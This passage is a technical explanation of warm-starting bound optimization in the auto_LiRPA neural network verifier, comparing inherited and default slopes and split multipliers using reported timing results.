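By default, auto_LiRPA starts saving only halfway through, so a 50-iteration run could lose an inherited starting point that was better than every point in the second half. It would be better for a warm-started verifier to save from the first iteration, though this would require more copying.

Keeping the higher of the parent's and child's bounds doesn't change the child's parameters. If the child's optimizer finished at a worse point, the grandchildren still start from that point unless the verifier also restores the better parameter values.

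### Why inheritance may still be the better choice

A misleading start matters less when the budget is too short for any start to reach the best bound. In the earlier example with trapped slopes, the warm start is stuck at −0.5, and the cold start takes about 30 iterations to pass it at a learning rate of 0.01. A verifier that stopped after 20 iterations would get about −0.6 from the cold start, so the warm start would give the better bound.

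Wang and colleagues' measurements also suggest how much is at stake. Besides the full method, they ran versions that optimized only the slopes or only the split multipliers. Without joint optimization of the intermediate bounds, the mean times were:

| Optimized parameters | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | 233.9 s | 148.5 s | 5.8 s |
| Split multipliers only | 174.1 s | 102.7 s | 5.7 s |
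| Both | 139.8 s | 91.0 s | 5.2 s |

Leaving the slopes unoptimized made the verifier about 25% slower on Base, 13% slower on Wide and 10% slower on Deep. An inherited slope can be worse than a default one, so the harm at a single node could exceed these figures. But if poor slopes typically did more harm than that, a verifier could go back to the defaults and accept the slowdown. Leaving out the split multipliers slowed it more, by about 67% on Base and 63% on Wide. On those two networks, a verifier's developers would probably gain more from choosing good starting values for the split multipliers than from repairing every stale slope.
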